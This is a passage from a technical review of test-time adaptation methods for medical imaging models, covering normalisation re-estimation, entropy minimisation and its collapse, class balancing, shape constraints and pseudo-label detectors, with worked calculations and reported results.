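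Layer normalisation and group normalisation, which many newer networks use, compute the mean and standard deviation across several features of one image, both in training and in use. The network therefore stores no training statistics to replace, and the other patients in a batch cannot affect the result. However, if a scanner changes one feature relative to the others, these layers do not undo the change.

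### When a change in patients looks like a change of scanner

Re-estimation assumes that the mix of patients stays the same. To see what happens otherwise, consider a feature that averages 0 in normal tissue and 4 in tumour, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. If a share π of the samples are tumours, the feature's overall mean and variance are

$$\mu=4\pi,\qquad \sigma^2=1+16\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Half of the training samples were tumours, so the stored mean is 2 and the stored standard deviation is 2.24. The model calls a sample a tumour if its normalised value is above 0. A faint tumour with a feature value of 3 has a normalised value of (3 − 2)/2.24 = +0.45, so the model correctly calls it a tumour.

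Now the model receives a batch with 90% tumours from the same scanner. The mean rises to 3.6 and the standard deviation falls to 1.56. The faint tumour scores (3 − 3.6)/1.56 = −0.38, so the model classifies it as normal. In a batch with 10% tumours, the mean is 0.4. The score of a normal sample with a value of 1 rises from −0.45 to +0.38, so the model wrongly classifies it as a tumour.

If the values follow bell curves, the error rates are:

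| Tumours in the batch | Cut-off on the original scale | Tumours missed | Normal samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 3.6 | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.4 | under 0.1% | 34% |

The cut-off also moves in the wrong direction. When 90% of samples are tumours, a borderline sample is more likely to be one, so the cut-off with the fewest errors, by Bayes' rule, is 1.45, not 3.6. Giving the old and new statistics equal weight would put the cut-off at 2.8. The model would then detect the faint tumour again, but it would still miss 12% of tumours.

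In *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) observed this effect in a model that detects fatty liver on ultrasound. They kept the hospital the same and changed only the share of patients with the disease.

| Images with fatty liver | Accuracy with stored statistics | Accuracy with re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
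| 84%, as in training | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| 50% | 71.9% | 67.2% |
| 100% | 92.2% | 84.4% |
| 0% | 51.6% | 21.9% |

In the last row, re-estimation led the model to call 78% of the healthy livers fatty.

Larger batches do not solve the problem if they contain the wrong mix of classes. When *TTN* (2023) sorted everyday photographs by class, so that most batches contained only one class, error rates were higher with larger batches than with small ones. The mix probably matters less for small lesions than for large lesions or whole-image diagnoses, because a nodule that covers a tiny part of a radiograph barely changes an average over the whole image.

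Both problems could have occurred together at Stanford. Oedema was much more common there than at NIH, so new statistics would have moved towards the oedema cases and tended to lower their scores. The same statistics might also have raised those scores by correcting for the different look of the radiographs. Without labels, the hospital could not have known which effect was larger.

The loss is harder to explain in *When Online Adaptation Hurts* (Huang, 2026), a self-described research draft. Huang replaced the normalisation statistics of a heart MRI model trained on Siemens scans, and the mean Dice on scans from three other manufacturers fell from 0.768 to 0.674. The paper does not report the batch size, so small batches and a different mix of images are both possible causes.

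To remedy this, Vianna and colleagues keep the stored statistics for the features that depend most on the diagnosis. Before delivery, the developer identifies these features by running labelled training images through the network one class at a time and measuring how far each feature's statistics move. At the new site, the software re-estimates the statistics of the other features. It re-estimates every feature in the first normalisation layer and none in the last, because deeper features tend to be more specific to a class. On single-class batches of everyday photographs, full re-estimation lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, and this version lowered it by 8.

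*Towards Real-World Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) keeps separate normalisation statistics for each class and combines them so that a common class does not dominate. When the images are unlabelled, the software has to sort them into classes by the model's own predictions.

### Learned prompts that leave the weights alone

Another approach changes the image until its features match the stored statistics. Chen, Pan and colleagues, in *Each Test Image Deserves A Specific Prompt*, do this with a prompt, a small set of numbers that the software learns for each image. Their method, VPTTA, multiplies only the lowest-frequency Fourier amplitudes by the prompt. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the prompt has just 75 numbers. The method works as follows:

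1. Compare the image's low-frequency amplitudes with those of up to 40 earlier images. Start from a weighted average of the prompts that worked for the 16 most similar ones.
2. Apply the prompt and run the fixed model. At each batch normalisation layer, compare the image's statistics with the target values.
3. Change the prompt by one gradient step to reduce the difference, then run the model again for the final prediction.
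4. Store the amplitudes and the prompt for later patients.

With J normalisation layers, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Bigl(\bigl|\mu_j^{\text{target}}-\mu_j^{\text{new}}\bigr|+\bigl|\sigma_j^{\text{target}}-\sigma_j^{\text{new}}\bigr|\Bigr)$$

A single step cannot bridge a large gap, so the targets start close to the new image's own statistics and gradually approach the stored ones. For the i-th image, the new statistics have the weight

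$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\sqrt{i/5}+1}$$

This is 0.69 for the first image, 0.5 for the fifth and 0.09 for the five-hundredth. The network also normalises with these mixed values.

On retinal photographs from five collections, VPTTA raised the mean Dice for two structures of the optic nerve from 0.659 to 0.719. The prompt alone raised it to 0.669. Adding the memory of earlier images raised it to 0.702, and adding the gradual targets gave the remaining gain. Some of that last gain may come from normalising with mixed statistics, which also works without a prompt.

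Keeping the weights fixed prevents one kind of accumulating error, but the memory still makes a patient's result depend on earlier patients. When Chen, Pan and colleagues ran through the collections three times, the mean Dice fell from 0.719 to 0.711. VPTTA also takes the average training image as its target, so the loss pushes an image towards that average even when the image differs because the patient has extensive disease. The prompt cannot redraw edges, so the danger is again greatest for broad, hazy lesions.

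*Exploiting Intermediate Reconstructions in Optical Coherence Tomography for Test-Time Adaption* (2026) also keeps the segmentation weights fixed. It trains a small extra network to adjust the normalisation statistics, aiming to make the predictions more confident.

### Adapting a large pretrained model

VPTTA needs stored statistics, which large models with layer normalisation, such as MedSAM, do not have. MedSAM is a segmentation model pretrained on many types of medical image. A user draws a box around a structure. A large encoder turns the image into an embedding (a grid of feature vectors), and a small decoder uses the embedding and the box to outline the structure.

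Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation for Foundation Medical Segmentation Model without Parametric Updates*, adjust the embedding separately for each image and leave all the weights alone. Each vector z in the grid corresponds to a patch X of 16 by 16 pixels. The software picks random pairs of positions inside the box and computes

$$L=\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{i,j}\tfrac12\,D(X_i,X_j)\,e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}$$

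where N′ is the number of vectors and D measures how much the pixel values in two patches differ. The loss is high when two patches look different but have similar vectors, so reducing it moves those vectors apart. A second term makes the model more confident about pixels that it already assigns to the structure with a probability of at least 0.95. After one step, the decoder draws the outline from the new embedding. The encoder, which accounts for 98.5% of the computation, runs only once, so adaptation takes less than a seventh of the computation of the cheapest method that updates weights.

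The mean Dice rose by 2.6 to 3.6 points for the optic disc, the optic cup and the grey matter of the spinal cord. Nearly all of the gain came from the first term. In one test on the optic disc, the first term raised the Dice from 0.860 to 0.899, and the second added only 0.003.

The first term relies on visible contrast. It helps little with a lesion that looks almost like its surroundings, and it may split a structure that a blood vessel or a shadow crosses. The tests also don't measure how often lesions are missed, because Chen, Luo and colleagues derived every box from an expert's outline. In a hospital, someone would have to find the lesion before the method could help outline it.

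## Updating the model to make its predictions more confident

Matching images or normalisation statistics to the training data doesn't change the network's weights. Other methods train some of those weights further on the new site's images, most often using the model's own uncertainty as the loss. Models tend to be right more often when they are confident, so making a model more confident may also make it more accurate. It often does, but it can also cause collapse, where the adapted model assigns nearly every image to the same class.

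### The Tent method

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, were the first to adapt a model to new images with this loss alone. It is the average entropy of the predictions. For a batch of B images,

$$L=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{c}p_{i,c}\ln p_{i,c}$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability that the model gives to class c on image i. The loss is 0 when the model is certain about every image and highest when it gives all classes the same probability. For each batch, the software does the following:

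1. Re-estimate the normalisation statistics from the batch and make the predictions.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient for γ and β, the numbers that rescale and shift each feature after normalisation.
3. Change γ and β by one gradient step. The new values apply from the next batch onwards.

These numbers make up less than 1% of the model's weights. Changing so few keeps the model close to what it learned in training. In the paper's experiments, updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model.

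On ImageNet-C, a set of everyday photographs with artificial noise, blur and bad weather, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating the statistics alone. But Tent raised the error rate from 71.3% to 79.8% for a model trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, probably because making a model more confident does little good when most of its predictions are wrong.

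Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues also warn that the entropy of a single prediction can be minimised trivially by giving all the probability to the most likely class. They relied on batches to prevent this, since all the images in a batch share the same γ and β. The calculation below shows when this fails.

### Why each step reinforces the current answer

Take a model with two classes, normal and tumour. Its last layer produces a number z, the logit, and the probability of tumour is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The model calls a sample a tumour if z is above 0. The entropy and its derivatives are

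$$H=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p),\qquad \frac{dH}{dp}=\ln\frac{1-p}{p}=-z,\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

and multiplying the two derivatives gives

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p)$$

A gradient step subtracts a multiple of this derivative, so it adds a multiple of $z\,p(1-p)$ to z. Since $p(1-p)$ is always positive, z moves further from 0. The term $z\,p(1-p)$ is 0.20 at z = 1, peaks at 0.22 near z = 1.5 and falls to 0.07 at z = 4.

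A sample therefore cannot change its own predicted class. Its class can change only through the effect of other samples on the weights they all share. The simplest shared weight is an offset b that the model adds to every logit.

Moving the offset sometimes helps. Suppose normal samples had logits of −2 and tumours +2 at the old hospital, and a new scanner raises every logit by 1, to −1 and +3. With equal numbers of each, every normal sample contributes a gradient of +0.20 and every tumour −0.14. The sum is positive, so the offset falls until the groups are back at −2 and +2. Any borderline normal samples that the scanner had pushed above 0 are then classified correctly again.

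Now suppose that a batch has three samples at z = −1 and one, a tumour, at z = +1. The gradient for the offset is

$$3(0.197)-0.197=+0.39$$

so the offset falls and all four samples move towards "normal". With a step size of 1, the tumour's logit goes from 1 to 0.61, 0.08 and then −0.54. After three steps the model calls all four samples normal, and every later step makes it more certain. The loss approaches 0, its ideal value, as the model becomes useless.

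*Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues, 2026) proves that the larger group always wins in this shared-offset model if both groups start at the same distance from 0 and that distance is at most about 0.77. The example shows that the larger group can also win from further away.

The same paper shows that real networks, which have more than one offset, can behave much like this. The researchers took a general model that outlines whatever a text prompt names and used it to outline skin lesions, which usually fill less of a photograph than the skin around them. When they took one entropy step on the numbers that represent the prompt, 99% of the squared change in the logits was a shift common to all pixels. Tent lowered the mean Dice from 0.486 to 0.427. An entropy method that tunes the prompt lowered it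 to 0.006, which means the model outlined almost none of the lesion area.

### Collapse between two hospitals

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, studied the problem on patches of breast cancer slides from five hospitals in the Camelyon collection. They trained a network on each hospital's patches and adapted it to each of the other four, giving 20 pairs. The networks used group normalisation, so the collapses described here did not come from re-estimated batch statistics. They adapted each network on 80% of the new hospital's patches and tested the final model on the remaining 20%. Accuracy averaged over the whole adaptation stream, by contrast, can look acceptable even if the model collapses near the end.

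Two pairs with the same source hospital had opposite outcomes:

| Transfer | Patches that are normal | Predicted normal before adaptation | Predicted normal after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 → 4 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 → 5 | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |

At hospital 5, the unadapted model classified 15.0% of patches as tumour when 50.4% were tumour. It therefore found at most 30% of the tumour patches, and after adaptation it found none.

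Nielen and colleagues trace the failure to the network's features, where the change of hospital had moved more than half of the tumour patches across the decision boundary into the normal group. Entropy minimisation leaves the boundary where it is and tightens the group on each side, so it moved the misplaced patches further into the normal group. At hospital 4 the initial bias was milder, and the same process mostly corrected it.

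The paper's figures for hospital 4 do not fully agree. A separate table gives the unadapted model a balanced accuracy of 92.2% there, but a model that classifies 37.2% of patches as tumour when 50.2% contain tumour could reach at most 87%. The contrast between the hospitals does not depend on the 92.2% figure.

Tent's average results hid these failures. Its mean balanced accuracy over all 20 pairs was 87.9%, slightly above the 87.4% without adaptation, but accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on what the paper calls a substantial fraction of pairs. At that mean, at most four pairs can have fallen to 50%, and if four did, the other 16 averaged about 97%. A hospital that chose Tent based on its mean could have got either result. Tent's results on fetal ultrasound were also mixed, with a loss of 10.5 points in one direction and a gain in the other.

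A hospital can recognise the initial bias as a warning sign only if it knows roughly what share of its images are abnormal. For example, a model that classifies 85% of patches as normal would be about right in a laboratory where 85% of patches are normal.

### Giving each predicted class equal weight

In the four-sample example, averaging the gradient within each predicted class and then adding the two averages gives 0.197 − 0.197 = 0. The offset therefore does not change, and the model still classifies the tumour correctly.

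Nielen and colleagues' correction, which they call DSBR, applies this idea to the whole model. With K classes, it multiplies the entropy of each image by

$$w=\frac{1}{K\,\hat P_k},\qquad \hat P_k\leftarrow 0.9\,\hat P_k+0.1\times(\text{share of class }k\text{ in the current batch})$$

where k is the class that the model predicts for the image and $\hat P_k$ is a running estimate of how often it predicts that class. If it calls 85% of patches normal, each of those has a weight of 0.59, and each predicted tumour has a weight of 3.33. The correction takes about as long to run as Tent.

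The researchers tested it on three more collections. Histopantum has slide patches from four types of cancer, MammoBench has mammograms from five datasets, and GliomaMRI has 1,146 brain scans with three subtypes of tumour. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent for a convolutional network. The imbalance is the ratio of the most common class to the rarest in the most uneven part of each collection. The SAR and DeYO methods discard unreliable images.

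| Collection | Imbalance | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | DeYO | Class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 1.0 | 87.4 | 87.9 | 87.4 | 92.7 | 96.5 |
| Histopantum | 1.7 | 86.6 | 88.5 | 86.6 | 76.1 | 89.9 |
| MammoBench | 5.2 | 59.4 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| GliomaMRI | 28.3 | 42.9 | 44.3 | 44.2 | – | 44.0 |

On Camelyon, no hospital pair collapsed with the correction, but the correction beat the best competitor by less than it beat Tent. ROID, which also averages the adapted weights with the original ones, reached 94.8%.

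The correction hardly improved the ranking of patches, raising the mean AUC on Camelyon from 0.970 without adaptation to 0.988, while Tent lowered it to 0.939. None of the methods tested improved the AUC much on average. Nielen and colleagues blame the entropy loss, because it raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. As with oedema at Stanford, the unadapted model mostly ranked the images correctly but had too many scores on the wrong side of the threshold. A hospital with some labelled patches might have achieved much of the gain by moving the threshold.

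The correction also does not make the probabilities reliable. It lowered the calibration error on Camelyon from 0.084 to 0.029, but raised it on MammoBench from 0.384 to 0.417. Calibration got worse in five of the eight combinations of collection and network type.

Wang, Webster-Ford and colleagues use a similar correction for outlines. Their method takes the most confident 20% of pixels from the predicted lesion and the same share from the background, treats those predictions as labels, and gives each group half of the total weight. This does not assume that lesion and background have equal areas. On the skin photographs, it raised the Dice score from 0.486 to 0.587, while the same procedure without the balancing scored 0.003. If the first prediction contains no lesion pixels, the method has nothing to give extra weight to. On healthy skin, a few pixels wrongly predicted as lesion would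 carry as much weight as the rest of the image.

### When cancers are rare

Equal weights suit Camelyon, where half the patches contain tumour, but in a screening programme nearly everyone is healthy. If the model flags 1% of images, each flagged image counts 99 times as much as an unflagged one. A single false alarm in a batch of 32 then has about three times the weight of the other 31 images combined.

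Suppose that, in the offset model, 97 of 100 screening images have a logit of −3 and the other three, mostly false alarms, are flagged with a logit of +1. With equal class weights, the gradient is 0.14 − 0.20 = −0.06, so the offset rises, and every patient's score with it, until the two groups are equally far from the threshold, at −2 and +2. Real patients' scores vary, so some healthy people would cross the threshold as the offset rose. Plain entropy minimisation would instead push every patient's score towards normal, including the scores of any patients with cancer.

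Balanced accuracy, the measure Nielen and colleagues report, can rise even when false alarms increase. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people screened have cancer, and adaptation raises sensitivity from 70% to 85% but lowers specificity from 95% to 88%. Balanced accuracy rises from 82.5% to 86.5%, while the screening programme finds 15 more cancers and recalls 693 more healthy people.

The published results do not settle the question. The largest gain came on the only balanced collection. On GliomaMRI, the most imbalanced collection, the correction gained about one point with the convolutional network and lost 0.7 points with a vision transformer. Nielen and colleagues attribute these results to poor source models trained on few scans, but the data don't show whether that or the imbalance is responsible. MammoBench's imbalance never exceeds about five to one, so it does not represent a screening population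 either.

They concede that the estimate of class shares can get worse when the mix of classes is uneven, or when batches are very small relative to the number of classes. In one of their tests, everyday photographs arrived sorted by class, and a vision transformer reached 42.2% accuracy with the correction, compared with 53.0% with Tent. When the photographs were shuffled, the correction gave 64.4%. A slower running estimate, which keeps 99% of its old value at each batch instead of 90%, raised the 42.2% to 56.2%. The correction does not always do worse than Tent when classes are uneven. On another set of photographs with very uneven classes, its balanced accuracy was about eight points higher.

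*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. It tests a method that steers predictions towards equal class shares, using streams of photographs whose class sizes are far from equal. When the model adapted quickly and tended to collapse, this wrong target still cut the error rate from 86.8% to 48.1%. When adaptation was slow and stable, the same target raised the error rate from 47.5% to 49.1%. The equal-share target therefore helped by protecting against collapse. Using the true shares lowered the error further. A hospital that knows from past reports how common a disease is among its patients could use that figure instead, but would have to update it when the patients change.

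### Discarding uncertain images

Some methods skip the images the model is least sure about. Xiao and Snoek credit one of them, EATA, with the finding that updates on high-entropy images can lower accuracy. EATA therefore updates the model only on images whose entropy is below a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) explains that SAR uses the same filter and also steers the model towards weights in a flat region of the loss, so that a bad update does less damage.

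In the four-sample example, every prediction has an entropy of 0.58, so a filter that accepts only values below 0.3 would discard all four and leave the model unchanged. Something similar may have happened in practice with SAR, which seems to have avoided collapse largely by changing the model very little. Its balanced accuracy matched that of the unadapted model to the decimal on three of the four medical collections, and its Dice on the skin photographs was 0.485, compared with 0.486 without adaptation.

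An entropy filter also lets confident errors through. If the model gives a patient with oedema a 0.07 probability of having it, the prediction's entropy is 0.25, so the image passes the filter and the update lowers that probability further.

Researchers disagree about why filtering sometimes helps. The SAR paper attributes collapse to a few images with very large gradients. Nielen and colleagues tested this by sorting images by the size of their initial gradient and adapting on one portion at a time. The portions with large gradients did no worse than the others, both in transfers that collapse and in those that succeed. They suggest instead that uncertain images lie near the decision boundary, where many misclassified images gather, and that removing them opens a gap that lets the two groups separate.

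*Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared SAR, which uses filtering, with a method that gives rare classes more weight. On everyday photographs, both did better than Tent, but SAR was more stable when batches were small and classes very uneven. Another filtering method, DeYO, distorts the shapes in each image and checks how much the prediction changes, assuming that a reliable prediction depends on shape. It gained 5.3 points on Camelyon but lost 10.5 on Histopantum, possibly because texture matters more than outline in some tissues.

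### Expected sizes and shapes

Organs offer a further constraint, because their usual size is known in advance. Bateson, Lombaert and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Shape Moments for Image Segmentation*, add a penalty to the entropy that grows as the predicted sizes depart from the expected ones:

$$L=\text{entropy}+\sum_k R_k\ln\frac{R_k}{\bar R_k}$$

Here $R_k$ is the share of the image that the model assigns to structure k, and $\bar R_k$ is a rough expected share from the clinical literature. An outline that has shrunk to nothing has no entropy, but the penalty still applies. Another term keeps a structure's centre in each slice close to its average position across the patient's slices. The software updates only γ and β, in 350 passes over one patient's scan.

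The researchers tested the method on a heart segmentation model trained on MRI and applied to CT, and on a prostate MRI segmentation model trained on scans from Boston and applied to scans from a Dutch hospital. The table shows the mean Dice scores.

| Method | Heart, MRI to CT | Prostate, new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 0.388 | 0.672 |
| Tent | 0.482 | 0.687 |
| Entropy and size | 0.742 | 0.753 |
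| Entropy, size and position | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| Model trained on labelled scans of the new type | 0.892 | 0.889 |

Tent's average for the heart again combines a gain and a loss. The Dice rose from 0.211 to 0.630 for the left ventricle but fell from 0.620 to 0.334 for the left atrium.

For the size constraint, Bateson and colleagues supplied a tag for every slice stating which structures it contains. Tent did not have this information, and a hospital may not have it either. Someone at the new site would have to provide the tags, or another model would have to predict them. The held-out test sets were also small, with four heart scans and ten prostate scans.

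Typical sizes can be wrong for unusual patients. For example, a penalty based on normal hearts shrinks the outline of an enlarged ventricle, although the enlargement may be the finding that matters. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism of fixed shape rules in general. *Constrained domain adaptation for Image segmentation* (2019) reports that outlines worsen only slowly as the expected size becomes less precise, so a rough estimate may be enough for most patients. There is no expected size for lesions, which many patients don't have.

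*Progressive Test Time Energy Adaptation for Medical Image Segmentation* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) replaces entropy with a second network that checks the outline's shape. Before delivery, the developer trains this network to tell correct pieces of an outline from faulty ones. The faulty pieces come mostly from running the segmentation model on images with small changes designed to cause errors. At the new site, the software adjusts the segmentation model's normalisation layers for ten steps so that the second network detects fewer faults. It restores the original weights before the next batch so that errors cannot build up.

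When a U-Net trained on one heart MRI dataset was applied to another, its Dice score for the left ventricle was 0.590 without adaptation, 0.658 with Tent and 0.769 with the shape network. The gap between the two methods was much smaller with MedNeXt, a newer segmentation network, where Tent reached 0.751 and the shape network 0.762. On spinal cord MRI, the shape network averaged 0.809 over six transfers and Tent averaged 0.621, but Tent scored higher in one of them, with 0.679 against 0.562.

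Like the autoencoder of Karani and colleagues, the shape network has learned only the anatomy in its training set, so it may treat a rare malformation as an error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly when the new images show something different, such as two chambers of the heart instead of four. They tested the method on organs but not on lesions.

### Diseases that occur together

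A chest radiograph model usually scores several diseases at once, and some of them tend to appear together, such as oedema and fluid around the lungs. Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Pathology Co-occurrence for Test-Time Adaptation in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, use these patterns to decide how far to trust each image. Their method, CoWA, counts how often the model flags each pair of diseases at the new site. If $P_{jk}$ is the share of images with both j and k, the strength of the link is

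$$M_{jk}=\frac{P_{jk}}{\sqrt{P_{jj}P_{kk}}}$$

For example, if the model flags fluid on 40% of images, oedema on 10% and both on 8%, the link is 0.4. For an image with predicted probabilities y, the method multiplies the entropy by

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert yy^{\top}-M\rVert^2}{\tau}\right)$$

but never by less than 0.01. An image whose predicted combination fits the usual pattern therefore has more influence on the update.

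Jeong and colleagues adapted models trained on two datasets, CheXpert (from Stanford) and NIH, to images from other hospitals. The table shows the mean AUC over six diseases, or five for VinDr.

| Transfer | Unadapted | New statistics only | Tent | EATA | CoWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert → MIMIC | 0.667 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| CheXpert → VinDr | 0.805 | 0.846 | 0.744 | 0.839 | 0.856 |
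| CheXpert → NIH | 0.646 | 0.670 | 0.540 | 0.663 | 0.668 |
| NIH → MIMIC | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| NIH → VinDr | 0.806 | 0.836 | 0.849 | 0.753 | 0.842 |
| NIH → CheXpert | 0.760 | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.769 | 0.779 |

Tent made the ranking worse in three of six transfers and brought it close to chance in the transfer from CheXpert to NIH. EATA's filtering of uncertain images prevented that failure but caused another in the transfer from NIH to VinDr. CoWA improved the mean AUC in every transfer, but most of its gain probably comes from the new normalisation statistics. Averaged over the six transfers, the AUC was 0.721 without adaptation, 0.739 with new statistics only and 0.747 with CoWA. The researchers also tuned CoWA's settings but used the published settings for the other methods, which may explain part of the remaining difference.

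Here too, the mean does not show a loss on one disease. In adapting from NIH to CheXpert, CoWA lowered the AUC for pneumothorax (air that has escaped around the lung) from 0.712 to 0.661. Pneumothorax is an emergency, so a hospital would not want worse results on it in exchange for better results on other diseases.

The formula also gives healthy patients very little influence. It sets the link between each disease and itself to 1, so with six diseases, a patient with no findings differs from M by at least 6. Even at 0.5, the largest τ the researchers tried, this patient's weight falls below the minimum, so the formula sets it to 0.01. The model would adapt mainly to patients with several diseases, who are a small minority in screening.

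The links come from the model's own predictions, so they can repeat its errors. If the model misses nearly all oedema at a new hospital, it will record that fluid usually appears there without oedema, and will treat images that fit this false pattern as more reliable. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that biases in a dataset may distort the links.

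## Learning from self-made labels as patients arrive

Entropy minimisation only strengthens or weakens the scores a model already gives. Other methods turn the model's predictions into pseudo-labels and train on them as if an expert had drawn them. For a detector, a pseudo-label is a box with a class, so training can also correct the boxes' positions. However, the model also trains on its own mistakes, and much of the research is about limiting the harm this causes.

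### A teacher and a student

Most of these detectors use two copies of the source model. The teacher makes the labels, and usually also the predictions that users see. The student trains on the labels. Abedi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FogTTA*, apply the scheme to a detector of cars and pedestrians in fog. That is outside medicine, but a lesion detector would follow the same steps:

1. Run the teacher on two lightly altered copies of the new image and pool the boxes.
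2. Discard boxes that score below a threshold, here 0.3, and remove duplicates by non-maximum suppression.
3. Alter the image strongly, with blur, heavy colour changes and erased patches.
4. Train the student for one step to return the teacher's boxes on the strongly altered copy.
5. Move the teacher slightly towards the student.

The light alterations keep labelling easy for the teacher, as *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) explains. The strong ones give the student something to learn, because its predictions on an identical image would mostly match the teacher's already. Strong alterations need care in medicine because an erased patch can cover a whole nodule, and training would then push the student to report a nodule that is missing from its copy of the image.

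The teacher's weights follow the student's as a moving average:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}}\leftarrow\mu\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\mu)\,\theta_{\text{student}}$$

Abedi and colleagues set μ to 0.999, so each update replaces 0.1% of the teacher. After n updates, the original teacher's weight is μⁿ. At a hospital taking 200 radiographs a day, that weight would fall to 37% after five days (1,000 updates) and 0.2% after a month. The rest comes from successive versions of the student. Since the student also started as a copy of the source model, the teacher may still resemble that model closely.

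Averaging filters out brief errors. If one odd image shifts the student and the next few shift it back, the teacher hardly moves. A lasting error still reaches the teacher, but more slowly. If the student shifts permanently, the teacher will have moved 63% of the way to the student's new position after 1,000 updates.

### How a missed lesion becomes background

When a detector trains on expert boxes, everything outside them counts as background. The same rule applies when it trains on the teacher's boxes, so anything the teacher missed also counts as background. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the logit at one location is p − y, where p is the student's score and y is 1 for a kept box and 0 for background.

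Suppose the teacher and student both give a real nodule a score of 0.4. At a threshold of 0.3, the software keeps the box, the gradient is −0.6, and the training step raises the student's score. At a threshold of 0.5, the software discards the box, the gradient is +0.4, and the step lowers the score. The teacher's score then falls too, and similar nodules score lower from then on. A classifier can avoid this by skipping an uncertain image, but a detector that drops an uncertain box normally still trains on that spot as background.

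The choice of threshold therefore decides which errors the training reinforces. Take 1,000 radiographs that contain 100 nodules, and suppose that the teacher's boxes divide as follows:

| Threshold | Nodules labelled correctly | Nodules labelled as background | Normal structures labelled as nodules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 60 | 10 |

At the high threshold, 80% of the boxes are correct, compared with 40% at the low one, but the student learns to ignore most of the nodules. A new scanner that lowers all the scores makes this worse, because a threshold that suited the old hospital then removes even more real lesions.

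### What detector studies measured

Abedi and colleagues found the same trade-off between precision and recall in the teacher's boxes on foggy images. A threshold of 0.3 gave the highest mAP@50, but they needed labelled foggy images to find it. Adaptation raised the score from 56.1% to 57.6% with the threshold and to 56.8% without it. A detector trained on labelled foggy images reached 60.8%. Part of the gain from adaptation came from a loss that gives less weight to kept boxes that are doubtful.

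Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Object Detection with Adaptive Monitoring and Randomized Restoration*, also worked with street scenes. In their system, fixed thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 gave a mean mAP@50 of 28.5%, 28.2% and 27.7%. A threshold that moved separately for each class gave 29.2%. For class c, with a mean predicted score of s̄, the rule is

$$\delta_c\leftarrow\beta\,\delta_c+(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\bar s_c}$$

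within fixed limits. With their best setting for ε, 1.3, a fall in the mean score from 0.5 to 0.3 would lower the threshold from 0.92 towards 0.71. This helps if fog, or a new scanner, has lowered the scores of real objects. In a screening clinic the mean could also fall because most patients are healthy and the only boxes left are weak false alarms. The rule would then let more of those in.

*CGSA* (2026) starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it along a cosine curve as the student improves. This requires knowing the number of steps in advance, but a hospital's stream of patients has no set end. *Simple Supervision Is Hard to Beat* (2026) requires a few labelled images from the new site, which it uses to lower the threshold for classes the teacher predicts too rarely and raise it for those it predicts too often. As the title suggests, training directly on those images is a strong alternative.

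Street scenes are full of objects, while most medical images contain few lesions or none. Images of engine blades are a closer parallel. In *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for scratches, dents and similar defects, with about 1.3 to 1.5 defects per image in their three test settings. Their filter keeps a box only if the confidence is above 0.25, the class probabilities are not too spread out, and the detector is reasonably sure of the position of each edge of the box. The table compares this with filtering by confidence alone. The loss is the fall in mAP@50 from the original to the new conditions.

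| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes among those kept, confidence only | 35.4% | 18.8% | 33.9% |
| Correct boxes among those kept, three checks | 64.8% | 48.1% | 77.2% |
| Loss without adaptation | 13.1 | 25.7 | 10.1 |
| Loss with confidence only | 10.9 | 38.3 | 12.5 |
| Loss with three checks | 5.1 | 8.5 | 5.9 |

When labels were filtered by confidence alone, adaptation did more harm than good in two of the three settings. The extra checks fixed that in those settings, but a tumour with hazy margins might fail the edge check even when the detection is right. Wang, Chen and colleagues also concede that the filter mainly removes false alarms and cannot recover defects that the teacher missed.

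For medical detectors, the evidence comes from mammography. *D-MASTER* (2024) reports that teacher–student detectors raise too many false alarms when they move between mammography datasets, and attributes this to poor pseudo-labels. *Context Aware Grounded Teacher for Source Free Object Detection* (Ashraf, Manna and colleagues, 2025) explains why losing access to the original training data makes the problem worse. Labelled images from the old hospital would keep correcting the student. Without them, the student passes its errors to the teacher, whose labels then get worse.

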